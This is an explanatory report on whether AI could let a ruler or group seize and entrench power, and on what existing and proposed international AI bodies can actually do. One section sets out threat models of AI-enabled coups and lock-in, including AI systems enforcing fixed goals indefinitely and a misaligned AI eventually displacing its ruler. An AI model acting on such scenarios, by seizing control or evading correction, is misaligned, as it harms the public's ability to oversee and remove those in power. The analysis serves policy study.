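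An elected leader may be able to seize power without a military coup. In what scholars call an executive coup, a head of state gradually fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law until nothing limits the office. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century that observers widely considered authoritarian by 2020. Such leaders have always needed supporters and have had to justify each step to them. AI could help with strategy and propaganda, find weaknesses in the constitution, and replace officials who objected. It could also expand surveillance, though how much surveillance strengthens a ruler is an empirical question.

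80,000 Hours notes that democracies rarely decline all the way into dictatorship. Courts, legislatures and rival politicians have a strong interest in resisting that decline, and they would have AI too. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it recommends. It still expects them to help, partly because removing some of them requires other people's agreement, and partly because many leaders would try to seize power only if it were easy.

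Gradual takeover by a head of state seems to me the most plausible of these routes, because it has happened many times without AI.

The routes that depend on robots or hacking have no precedent. Davidson thinks the risk is very large in fairly autocratic countries, such as China and Russia, because their leaders have completed at least half the process.

### Why control might last

After a coup, the new rulers would face the kind of resistance that defeated Kapp. Forethought argues that strikes and civil disobedience might fail if AI could do the strikers' work. The rulers could then replace even the allies who had helped them into power, and would no longer need anyone's cooperation.

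In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), also from Forethought, Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider how long such an arrangement could survive. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Their argument has three parts:

1. **Goals can stay the same.** A human institution's purpose shifts as people reinterpret it. Computers can store a detailed description of a goal in many places and correct any copying errors, so it need not change over time.
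2. **AI can enforce the goals.** AI systems that share the goals could run the institution and check one another's conduct. If one began to drift, the others could restore it from an earlier copy.
3. **Nobody has to inherit power.** People age and die, but an AI system can go on running on new hardware.

This arrangement would remove both weaknesses that Caplan found in totalitarian governments. An AI official with fixed goals would not lose faith in the system, and policy would not have to change when the founder died.

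Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution of this kind and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years. They claim only that technology would permit this, not that anyone will do it. In their example, powerful states create the institution by agreement, so the argument applies to global governance as well as to coups.

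The argument assumes that developers can reliably give AI the goals they intend. If they mistakenly think they have done so, the AI might eventually displace the ruler. Davidson accepted this in the AXRP interview, but pointed out that the coup could still happen first. The public would lose control whether the ruler or the AI ended up in power.

Other countries are a more promising source of resistance. 80,000 Hours points out that no single institution, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions today, so seizing one may fall far short of controlling the future. Forethought replies that very rapid progress could let the leading country dominate the others, and whoever seized that country might then control the world. But without a lasting technological lead, a locked-in dictatorship would still face the foreign rivals Caplan described.

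Fixed goals also leave room for interpretation, because no set of instructions covers every case. Forethought considers having AI systems defer to a committee that interprets their rules, much as courts interpret the law. It warns that if powerful AI systems throughout society deferred to the committee completely, the committee could stage a coup. Courts cannot do this today, because soldiers and officials would ignore a court that claimed to run the country.

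### What the group would have to control

The mechanism requires four assets. One is compute, meaning the hardware and processing power that developers need to train and run AI.

| Asset | What it gives the group | What to look for in an international body |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Planning, hacking, weapons design and administrative work | Does it own or run frontier models, or decide which rules they follow? |
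| Compute | Enough copies of a model to replace a large workforce | Does it operate data centres, or can it stop others from using theirs? |
| Armed force | The means to defeat people who resist | Does it command troops or autonomous weapons directly? |
| Command over officials | Control of laws, budgets and police | Can it instruct, appoint or dismiss national officials? |

A group can start with only some of the four assets. A head of state has authority over officials and the armed forces, but must obtain AI that will obey. The head of an AI company has models and often compute, but no army and no authority over the government. Forethought considers these people and senior military officers the biggest risks, and each already holds at least one of the assets.

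The staff of an international body, known as its secretariat, might start with no data centres or AI models of its own. Inspecting a data centre would not let it run one, and setting a test for a model would not let it use the model. If it could only inspect and report, it would need governments or companies to supply everything else, and they could refuse.

A body could still help another group without holding the assets itself. If a state or company captured a body that decided who may train frontier models, it could use the body's rules to shut out competitors and give itself exclusive access with legal backing. A body that interpreted the rules for everyone's AI systems could have similar influence, even if it owned no computers.

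International bodies could also make a coup harder. Forethought lists officials from international organisations among the outsiders who might share access to powerful strategic AI, so that no small group has it alone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. Those countries would probably need some agreement with each other to do this.

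Judging a particular body therefore means finding out which of the four assets its secretariat would control, which it could deny to others, and whether member states could take those powers back. The places to check are its founding documents, budget and staffing rules.

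## Weigh what has been measured about AI and political control

Robot armies are still a prediction, but police forces have been buying AI since the 2010s, so researchers can measure some of its political effects. Most have studied repression, asking whether governments with more AI face fewer protests. Evidence that AI improves repression doesn't show that it concentrates power or entrenches a government, because a government can get much better at preventing protests and still lose the next election.

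### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The most careful of these studies is *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Beraja, Kao and colleagues. They asked whether China's prefectures, the level of government below the province, buy facial-recognition AI after unrest, and whether the AI then reduces unrest. Their data covered 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and almost 3 million government contracts, including 28,023 between public-security agencies and AI firms. One 2018 contract, for a city's police in Heilongjiang province, required a system covering at least 30 million people.

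Unrest led police to buy more AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), police purchases of AI rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest.

Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To deal with this, the researchers used the weather, which affects whether angry people protest but gives the police no other obvious reason to buy facial recognition. An algorithm searched 18 weather measures for combinations that predicted local unrest, particularly on days when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. When the researchers counted only the unrest that these combinations predicted, the effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38.

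It is harder to tell whether the AI then reduces unrest. Police buy most of it where people protest most, so a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues instead examined how prefectures with different amounts of police AI responded to weather that favours protest. In simplified form, their model is:

Unrest = a × (police AI) + b × (protest weather) + c × (police AI × protest weather) + other factors

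Here b is the effect of protest weather in a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, estimated at 0.92. The change in that effect with each additional standard deviation of AI is c, estimated at −0.23. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI than average, the estimated effect was therefore 0.69, about a quarter less.

The researchers then replaced police AI with other things that might explain the result:

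| What the prefecture had more of | Change in the effect of protest weather | Standard error of the change | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police AI | −0.23 | 0.12 | 25% |
| Police AI and cameras together | −0.57 | 0.23 | 62% |
| AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools | −0.04 | 0.03 | 5% |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | −0.01 | 0.02 | 1% |

The third row makes it less likely that modern, well-run prefectures simply have less unrest, since they would presumably buy AI for hospitals and schools too. Cameras without facial recognition did not suppress unrest either.

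The design still has a weakness, because the amount of AI a prefecture owns is not close to random, as the weather is. A prefecture that bought a lot of AI may also have recruited more informers or paid off more complainants, and these tests rule out only some such explanations. The estimate is also imprecise, since its standard error with all the economic controls included is compatible with a reduction of about 2 to 54 per cent.

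This is good evidence of more effective repression, but much weaker evidence of concentration of power. Police forces did hire fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and gave more of the new recruits desk jobs. That bears on concentration because a state that needs fewer officers has fewer people who can refuse its orders, but these forces were still far from doing without officers.

The paper's summary also says that AI "entrenches the regime", which goes further than the measurements. The researchers counted episodes of unrest, not threats to the Communist Party's hold on power, and the party had already ruled for more than sixty years when these purchases began. The researchers themselves say they do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI.

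Their argument for entrenchment depends on a feedback loop. Firms that won a police contract after unrest had produced about 49 per cent more software two years later, including products for ordinary businesses, and were more likely to start exporting. So repression helped to pay for better AI, which the state could use for more repression. This could keep an autocracy stable and inventive, but the researchers accept that its other practices, such as seizing successful companies, might break the loop.

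### Identifying people and talking them round

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, offers a reason why cameras achieve so little alone. The researchers used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images of China, then compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. The number of cameras had no reliable effect on the total number of protests in a city. In the most closely watched places, cameras reduced protest only within about 200 metres, and some protests may have moved a little further away.

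The authors' explanation is that people avoid protesting in front of a camera, while facial recognition lets the police identify organisers and stop them before a crowd gathers. The link between facial recognition and fewer protests is a correlation, so it is weaker evidence than the weather study. But both studies suggest that cameras do little to reduce protest across a city unless software can identify the people they record.

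Chinese local governments also use human agents, who patrol neighbourhoods and settle complaints. According to Just Tech's *Under Watchful Eyes*, an agent loses one point for failing to record patrols, but between two and five for failing to settle complaints and prevent collective action. Both agents and digital surveillance reduced the number of protests. Having more agents also made complaints less likely to turn into unrest, which digital surveillance did not, because agents knew what worried their neighbours and could reassure them. This too is evidence of better repression, but the government still depended on people, and an agent who knows the neighbours well may come to sympathise with them.

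China also controls what AI tells its users. Rules in force since August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek avoid subjects like the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. This censorship is a form of repression, but it doesn't show that the Communist Party has become harder to remove.

### Who buys surveillance AI

Many other governments have bought similar systems. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), Beraja, Kao and the same co-authors collected data on 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021 in which suppliers in 36 countries sold surveillance AI to buyers in 136. China had 250 export deals and the United States had 215.

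The average mature democracy made 18.2 such deals, compared with 8.5 for the average autocracy or weak democracy. But mature democracies are richer and buy more advanced technology of every kind. After adjusting for this, the researchers found that autocracies and weak democracies bought more surveillance AI than their other purchases would suggest, particularly from China. American exports showed no such pattern. Foreign aid did not explain the difference, but sellers' decisions may partly explain it, because IBM, Microsoft and Google had all restricted their own exports.

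Autocracies and weak democracies bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. Their purchases had not been rising beforehand, and they did not buy more of other advanced technologies in those years. Mature democracies did not buy more surveillance AI during unrest. This suggests that governments wanted the systems for political control, but it doesn't show how well the systems worked.

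The same study comes closest to measuring concentration and entrenchment. Purchases during unrest coincided with a decline in political institutions. In an article for interest.co.nz, the researchers say they do not think the AI caused the decline, and attribute both the purchases and the decline to a government's effort to gain more control. They also found suggestive evidence that autocracies and weak democracies that imported a lot of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest were less likely to become mature democracies than similar countries that imported little. This finding is about entrenchment, but the AI may not be the cause, because rulers determined to stay in power may buy more of everything that could help them, including weapons. Mature democracies that bought the same Chinese systems showed no decline in the quality of their elections.

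More recent figures from Africa cover only government spending. African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression* cites a March 2026 study that found 11 governments had spent over $2 billion on AI surveillance systems. Nigeria spent more than $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) describes such systems as tools of tyranny that governments sell to the public as safety upgrades. But buying them does not by itself protect a government from losing an election. Ruling parties have lost national elections in three of the 11 countries, in Zambia in 2021 and in Senegal and Mauritius in 2024. In Mauritius, where leaked phone recordings had caused a wiretapping scandal shortly before the vote, the opposition won 60 of the 62 directly elected seats.

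Democracies also use AI against protesters. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI makes surveillance much cheaper and hides who is responsible for it, but does not create authoritarian practices. The Human Rights Foundation, a campaign group, reports in its *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter* that during recent mass protests by young people in India, police used vans with facial recognition and 360-degree cameras to scan the crowds and compare faces with their databases. Activists have challenged this in court, including in the Delhi High Court. The vans show that police have a greater capacity for repression. Whether they also concentrate power depends on whether judges can still order the police to stop using them and whether the police obey.

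Some governments also use spyware, online harassment and disinformation against exiled journalists and dissidents, according to the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL 2026). If this became common and effective, emigration would no longer offer the safety that Caplan's argument relies on. The evidence is thin, however. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Is Powering Transnational Repression* acknowledges gaps in what is known, because victims take risks when they report attacks and outsiders can rarely examine the systems. It also lists some tools that governments could use but may not have used yet.

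### What 272 experts expect

None of these studies covers the more capable AI that worries Forethought. For such systems, researchers have to rely on judgement. Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and ran a three-round Delphi survey between September and November 2025. In a Delphi survey, experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own answers.

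Experts skipped any of the 24 risks they knew nothing about. For each risk they rated, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks, then assuming that they take pragmatic and cost-effective ones.

Without new measures, "power centralization" had an average severity of 3.47 out of 5. It ranked fourth, but the gap is small because the top three risks all scored 3.49. The experts gave it an 18 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, or 11 per cent with the pragmatic measures. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts which three risks concerned them most, 23.5 per cent included power centralization. They chose only weapons and cyberattacks more often.

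The experts behind the 18 per cent figure were rating a risk that combined the concentration of power and resources with an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so the figure is not an estimate of the chance of permanent dictatorship. Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. One expert might have been thinking of monopolies that cost consumers more than $100 billion, and another of a regime that nobody could remove.

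Expertise in AI risk also doesn't make someone good at forecasting. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasts do. People who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than their colleagues. In this panel, 79 per cent came from Europe or North America. The experts disagreed most about the likelihood of the worst outcomes. Many specialists take greater concentration seriously, but their answers don't establish how likely it is or whether it would last.

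The survey also had no question about whether a global body would make matters better or worse. For most risks, the panel gave the main responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Many people who worry about concentrated power therefore want more governance, though not necessarily by an international organisation.

### When surveillance fails, and who else has AI

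Surveillance has not always prevented unrest, even in China. In November 2022, after a deadly fire in an apartment block in Ürümqi, people in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities protested against Covid lockdowns. Some called for Xi Jinping to step down. The government dropped most of its Covid restrictions within two weeks. Surveillance did help the police punish people afterwards. They traced some of the protesters, partly through their phones.

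Kenya's spending on surveillance did not stop crowds from entering its parliament in June 2024, after which President William Ruto withdrew the tax bill they opposed. In Bangladesh that summer, Sheikh Hasina's government could intercept phone calls and messages, and it shut down the internet during student protests. She fled the country on 5 August, after the army decided not to fire on the crowds. Most of her government's equipment was not AI, but the case shows that a ruler who can identify protesters still needs people to act on that information, at least until machines can replace soldiers.

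These cases refute the idea that surveillance makes a ruler secure, but they can't show how much it helps, because protests that police prevent leave little trace. The statistical studies from China are better evidence on that question.

AI has also spread to people outside government. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, without a company watching how they use it. The best of these models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the strongest public models, though the leading laboratories also have better unreleased ones. People can also retrain open-weight models to remove some censorship. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1 model that answered political questions the original had avoided.

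Opposition groups and journalists already use AI. In December 2023, Pakistan's former prime minister Imran Khan addressed an online rally from prison in an AI-generated voice. Two months later, candidates backed by his party won more seats than any other group, but his rivals formed the government. In Venezuela, reporters who feared arrest after the disputed election of July 2024 had AI-generated presenters read their news. Nicolás Maduro still began another term in January 2025. The Human Rights Foundation is trying to give human rights defenders open-source AI agents that they can run privately.

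So AI has helped people to speak when a government wanted them silent, but it did not give them power in either country. A better model would have made little difference, because the police have things a journalist cannot download, such as a database of millions of faces, a network of cameras and the authority to make arrests. The spread of AI also helps governments that could not develop it themselves, as the trade in surveillance systems shows. This spread is better evidence against one company or country keeping a technological lead than against a ruler controlling a population.

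### What applies to a global body

Evidence from national governments is relevant to a global body only if that body has comparable powers. Facial recognition reduced unrest in China because the police who used it could question and detain the people it identified. An international inspectorate might use similar software to search data centre records, but without police or an identity database it could not use it to suppress a protest. The Chinese evidence would become relevant if the body could hold data on private citizens and order their arrest, or require governments to do so.

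The evidence is also relevant to the fear that governments will use a global body as a pretext for surveillance. Governments bought these systems after unrest at home, from companies eager to sell, and needed no treaty to justify them. A treaty would be a more useful pretext in a mature democracy, where a government may have to defend its surveillance in court.

Supporters of a global body should not claim too much from this evidence either. The police systems in these studies predate ChatGPT, and none of them needed a frontier model, so a body that regulated only frontier AI would not reduce that kind of surveillance.

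## Read what the bodies can actually do

Finding out what a global body can do requires reading its mandate, the legal text in which states set out its powers. The mandate may be a treaty, a UN General Assembly resolution or, in the European Union (EU), a regulation.

### Seven questions for any mandate

1. Who decides? Find the group that votes, the majority it needs, and whoever appoints its members.
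2. Who pays? Compulsory dues make a body less dependent on any one donor. If it lives on voluntary contributions, a large donor can steer its work, or stop it by not paying.
3. Do states have to belong? Some rules bind only the states that sign them, while others bind every member of the UN.
4. What may the body inspect? Inspectors who can check only what a state declares are much weaker than inspectors who can go anywhere at short notice.
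5. What may it order? The verbs matter here. "Explore", "encourage" and "recommend" leave the choice to states, while "decide" and "shall" usually create a duty.
6. Who enforces an order? The body may have its own penalties, or it may have to ask governments to act.
7. Who can block a decision, or leave? Check for vetoes, for courts that can overturn a decision, and for how much notice a departing member must give.

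One broad legal right doesn't make a body powerful. For example, an agency with sweeping inspection rights may still achieve little if the states it most needs to inspect can refuse.

### Five existing bodies

Four of the bodies below are global. The fifth, the EU's AI Office, is regional, but it is an example of an AI regulator with real penalties.

| Body | Founding text | Who decides | Money | Staff |
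|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | General Assembly resolution 79/325 (2025) | 40 experts, whom the Assembly appoints for three years | UN Secretariat resources and voluntary contributions | UN Secretariat staff support it |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | The same resolution | Nobody; two co-chairs sum up the discussion | As for the panel | As for the panel |
| UN Security Council | UN Charter (1945) | 15 states, by nine votes and no veto | UN regular budget, about $3.45 billion in 2026 for the whole organisation | UN Secretariat staff serve it |
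| EU AI Office | European Commission decision and AI Act (both 2024) | The Commission | About €46 million at its launch, from the EU budget | More than 125 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Statute (1956) | A board of 35 states | More than €400 million a year, mainly compulsory dues, plus voluntary funds | About 2,500 |

The remaining questions are about what each body can do to a state or company that disagrees with it.

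| Body | Whom it binds | What it may inspect | What it may order | Who enforces | Who can block it or leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Nobody | Nothing; it reviews existing research | Nothing | Nobody | Any state can ignore it |
| Global Dialogue | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing | Nobody | Any state can stay away |
| Security Council | All 193 UN members | Whatever it authorises | Sanctions, armed force and other measures | Member states | Five states have a veto; the Charter has no exit clause |
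| EU AI Office | Developers that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU | Documents and models, including source code | Changes to a model, or its withdrawal from the market | The Commission, through fines | The EU's courts can overturn a fine; developers can leave the market |
| IAEA | States with inspection agreements | Nuclear material and sites, within the terms of each agreement | Corrective action | Mainly the Security Council | No veto on the board; states can leave |

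The panel and the Dialogue are as weak as Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said they were. The panel publishes an annual report that must not prescribe policy, and the founding resolution limits both bodies to non-military matters. The Dialogue meets for at most two days at a time, and the resolution scheduled meetings in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The US had no veto and lost the vote, but the result placed no duty on it or on any American company.

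The EU AI Office has far more power over developers. It belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The largest possible fine is:

Maximum fine = the greater of 3% of worldwide annual turnover and €15 million

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay a fine of up to €600 million. The Office has concentrated some power over AI companies in Brussels, but it has not become hard to remove. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, the EU's courts can cancel or reduce a fine, and a country can leave the EU, as Britain did in 2020.

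Only the UN Security Council has coercive power over the whole world. Its mandate doesn't mention AI, but the Charter lets the Council decide what counts as a threat to peace, so it could order every country to shut down a certain kind of AI project without a new treaty. Any permanent member could veto such an order.

### How a nuclear case reaches the Security Council

Supporters of an AI inspectorate usually point to the IAEA, so it helps to know what happens when its inspectors find something wrong. A case goes through four stages:

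1. Inspectors compare what a state has declared with what they find. They count material, read cameras and seals, and take samples.
2. If the state can't explain a discrepancy, the agency's director general reports it to the Board of Governors, on which 35 states sit.
3. The board votes, normally by simple majority. If it finds that the state has broken its agreement, it calls on the state to put things right and reports the case to the Security Council.
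4. The Council decides whether to do anything. It can make demands, impose sanctions or leave the matter alone.

Iran's case went through all four steps. In September 2005, with Russia and China abstaining, the IAEA board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. In February 2006 it voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The Council imposed sanctions that December, 15 months after the board's first finding, and could do so only because all five permanent members accepted them.

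Syria's case stopped at the last stage. Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in 2007, and the agency later concluded that it was very likely an undeclared nuclear reactor. In June 2011 the board reported Syria to the Council by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China, which both had a veto in the Council, voted against. The Council took no action.

North Korea avoided inspections by leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept them. In 1993 the agency asked to inspect two sites that North Korea had not declared. North Korea refused and announced that it would withdraw from the treaty, and the Council only urged it to cooperate. North Korea suspended that withdrawal, but it left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

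A great power can also protect itself or an ally without vetoing sanctions. The five states with vetoes are also the five that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers. It does not oblige them to accept inspection, and they let the agency into only the civilian sites they choose to offer. A permanent member can also hinder the enforcement of sanctions the Council has already imposed, as Russia did in March 2024 when it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

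The US and China, which lead in frontier AI, both hold vetoes on the UN Security Council, so a body that copied the IAEA would be weakest against the two countries where most of the danger lies. Trump's fear that such a body would control the United States is therefore hard to reconcile with the model that supporters of the idea have in mind. A smaller country has better reason to worry, since the agency might hold its developers to rules that American and Chinese developers could escape.

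### What the September call asks for

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched their proposal on 21 September 2026. Støre compared the institution he wanted to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The full text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), is less than a page long and asks for three things. Companies should have transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and access for independent evaluators. Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members should "explore creating" an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

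Some news reports made the declaration sound stronger than it is. Gulf News wrote of binding measures, and ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) described a global regulator under the UN. The text never uses the word "binding". It calls for "mandatory" testing but doesn't specify whose law would require it, and it asks states only to consider an institution. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) correctly noted that the declaration creates no agency and sets no thresholds. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* pointed out that it doesn't ask for a slowdown either.

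The call leaves most of the seven questions unanswered. It doesn't specify who would run the institution, who would pay for it, whether states could leave or who would punish a breach. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors into data centres, or just publishing methods that governments use to check one another. "Convene states" means calling a meeting, which is a threat only if the meeting has the power to give orders. The text has too little detail to show whether the institution would be dangerous or safe.

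Twenty-two leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch. Some reports counted 21 or 22 countries, presumably because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The US, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign at the launch, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The call stayed open to new signatures, but ChannelNews reported three days after the launch that France and Britain had still not signed.

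Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that seeking a global agreement is the wrong approach, because negotiations take years and companies can carry on in the meantime. He wants the EU and the US to enforce the laws they already have, with prison for executives or fines in the billions. That would leave power with national and European courts, which already have ways to correct their mistakes. But it would do little about a developer in a country that chose not to prosecute.

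### What the Paris declaration asks for

On 9 November, French president Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of whom joined by video. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), in which both governments and companies make promises. The text cites the September call as part of its groundwork and says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

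ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) lists the commitments. The signatories will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish the non-sensitive results in a shared public repository. They will strengthen early warnings of serious incidents and study whether to create a special mechanism for international cooperation. Governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. Developers will disclose known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and set up ways to shut the models down.

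Under this arrangement, developers control whether their AI systems are shut down. No international official can order a shutdown, and the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power.

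Six countries signed the declaration: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. All except France had already signed the September call, so the declaration added only one government. It also added ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google or Meta. Companies therefore outnumber states among the signatories, and they will help build the framework that evaluators use to assess the companies' own models. They have the knowledge to do it well, but the arrangement makes capture by the companies a more realistic concern than takeover.

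### Where the four powers stand

The United States and China signed neither text. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still took part in the Paris meeting, which fits the distinction White House adviser Michael Kratsios drew between dialogue and governance. China proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025 and offered to host it in Shanghai. Both governments have rejected calls to slow AI development for the sake of safety, according to *22 nations, incluant plusieurs pays européens, soutiennent l'appel visant à maintenir l'IA* (2026).

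Britain seems to disagree mainly about the forum. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, joined the Paris meeting without signing, and wants to broker an agreement when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Three days after the meeting, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to look for ways their initiatives could support each other, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*.

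France wants international rules, and ChannelNews suggests that it held back in September because it preferred to launch its own text. France also worries about depending on American technology. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and the company took two of them offline to comply. Macron called this a "strictly nationalist" response and asked the US not to keep the best AI to itself, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). Neither the September call nor the Paris declaration would give an international body the power the US government used to restrict access to these models.

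France may also be wary of sharing the lead in Europe. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* reports that the list of participants in Paris included no official EU representative, even though the EU makes many of the rules in this area.

### Which powers could grow without new consent

The description so far covers the bodies as they are now, but Kratsios warned about how they might change over time. For each power a body might seek, a useful test is whether a state that objected could refuse.

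A state can usually refuse an international body's most intrusive powers. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA checked its declared sites. The agency had the authority to make some reforms without asking states to sign anything, such as taking environmental samples at places inspectors could already visit. Wider access to information and places needed a new agreement, the Additional Protocol of 1997, which each state could accept or reject. About 140 states have brought it into force. Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

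Sometimes a majority can extend a body's powers over a great power's objection. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could at first establish whether chemical weapons had been used in Syria, but not who had used them. A separate UN investigation named culprits until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to let its own staff name them. Russia argued that this went beyond the treaty, but it had no veto there. Punishing those the OPCW named was still up to governments and the Security Council.

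The UN Security Council has the strongest powers of these bodies. In September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' assets. Until then, it had mostly dealt with particular conflicts, and states had made general rules by treaty. Now the Council's 15 members had made a permanent rule for all 189 UN member states, 174 of which had no vote. In 2004 it similarly required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists.

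Nothing in the Charter would prevent a third resolution of this kind, about frontier AI. If the US and China agreed on controls and the other permanent members did not object, those controls could bind countries that never accepted them. This would not require the UN panel, the Dialogue or any new institution. Critics of global governance rarely mention this route, perhaps because the US would have to vote for the resolution or let it pass.

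A regulator can also expand its authority by moving a threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and therefore places extra duties on its developer. The Commission can change that number without a new law, unless Parliament or the member governments object within a few months. This is sensible because the technology changes quickly, but it lets the regulator largely decide whom it regulates. The September call could lead to a similar power. If the new institution set its own "capability thresholds", it could cover more developers by lowering them. That would be harmless as long as crossing a threshold led only to a meeting, but much more serious if it ever led to an inspection or a ban.

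States can also formally consent to demands that they have little real choice about. During the 1980s and 1990s the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble, extended its loan conditions from budgets and exchange rates to privatisation, trade and banking. Borrowers agreed to the terms, but many had nowhere else to borrow. An AI body could put its members in the same position if it controlled access to chips or permission to train models. It could then keep adding demands, and states would accept them in what looked like voluntary agreements.

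The UN panel has none of these routes to coercive power. The General Assembly could vote to have it cover more subjects or report more often, but the Assembly can only make recommendations to states on such matters, so it cannot give the panel the power to compel them. The panel could gain influence if rich donors paid for a larger programme, and it would then be important to watch who the donors were.

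### What a crisis changes

One objection is that all this describes calm times, and that after a disaster, frightened governments would give a weak body whatever it asks for. Thiel's argument about fear depends on something like this, and the September 2001 resolution shows that it can happen within three weeks.

But the same autumn provides a counterexample. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States while governments were debating how to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons. The US had rejected a draft inspection system in July, saying it would expose military and commercial secrets without catching cheats. It kept that position after the attacks, and in December it proposed ending the negotiations. The convention still has no inspectors, only a support office with a handful of staff.

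The World Health Organization (WHO) gained much more power after the outbreak of the lung disease SARS than after Covid-19, which killed far more people. In 2003, during the SARS outbreak, it advised travellers to avoid cities such as Toronto and Beijing, although its rules gave it no clear authority to do so. Governments then wrote a version of that power into the rules they agreed in 2005. After Covid-19, the pandemic agreement of May 2025 stated that WHO staff gain no power to order lockdowns or vaccinations, and it can bind only the countries that ratify it. The United States, once the organisation's largest donor, left in January 2026.

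Powerful states account for much of the difference. The Security Council could act in 2001 because all its permanent members wanted the same thing, while one government's opposition ended the talks on germ weapons. The scale of the disaster seems to matter less than whether the strongest countries expect the new rules to bind mainly others.

The OPCW example shows that a determined majority can sometimes bypass them, but only where the treaty allows it and only to gain a modest power.

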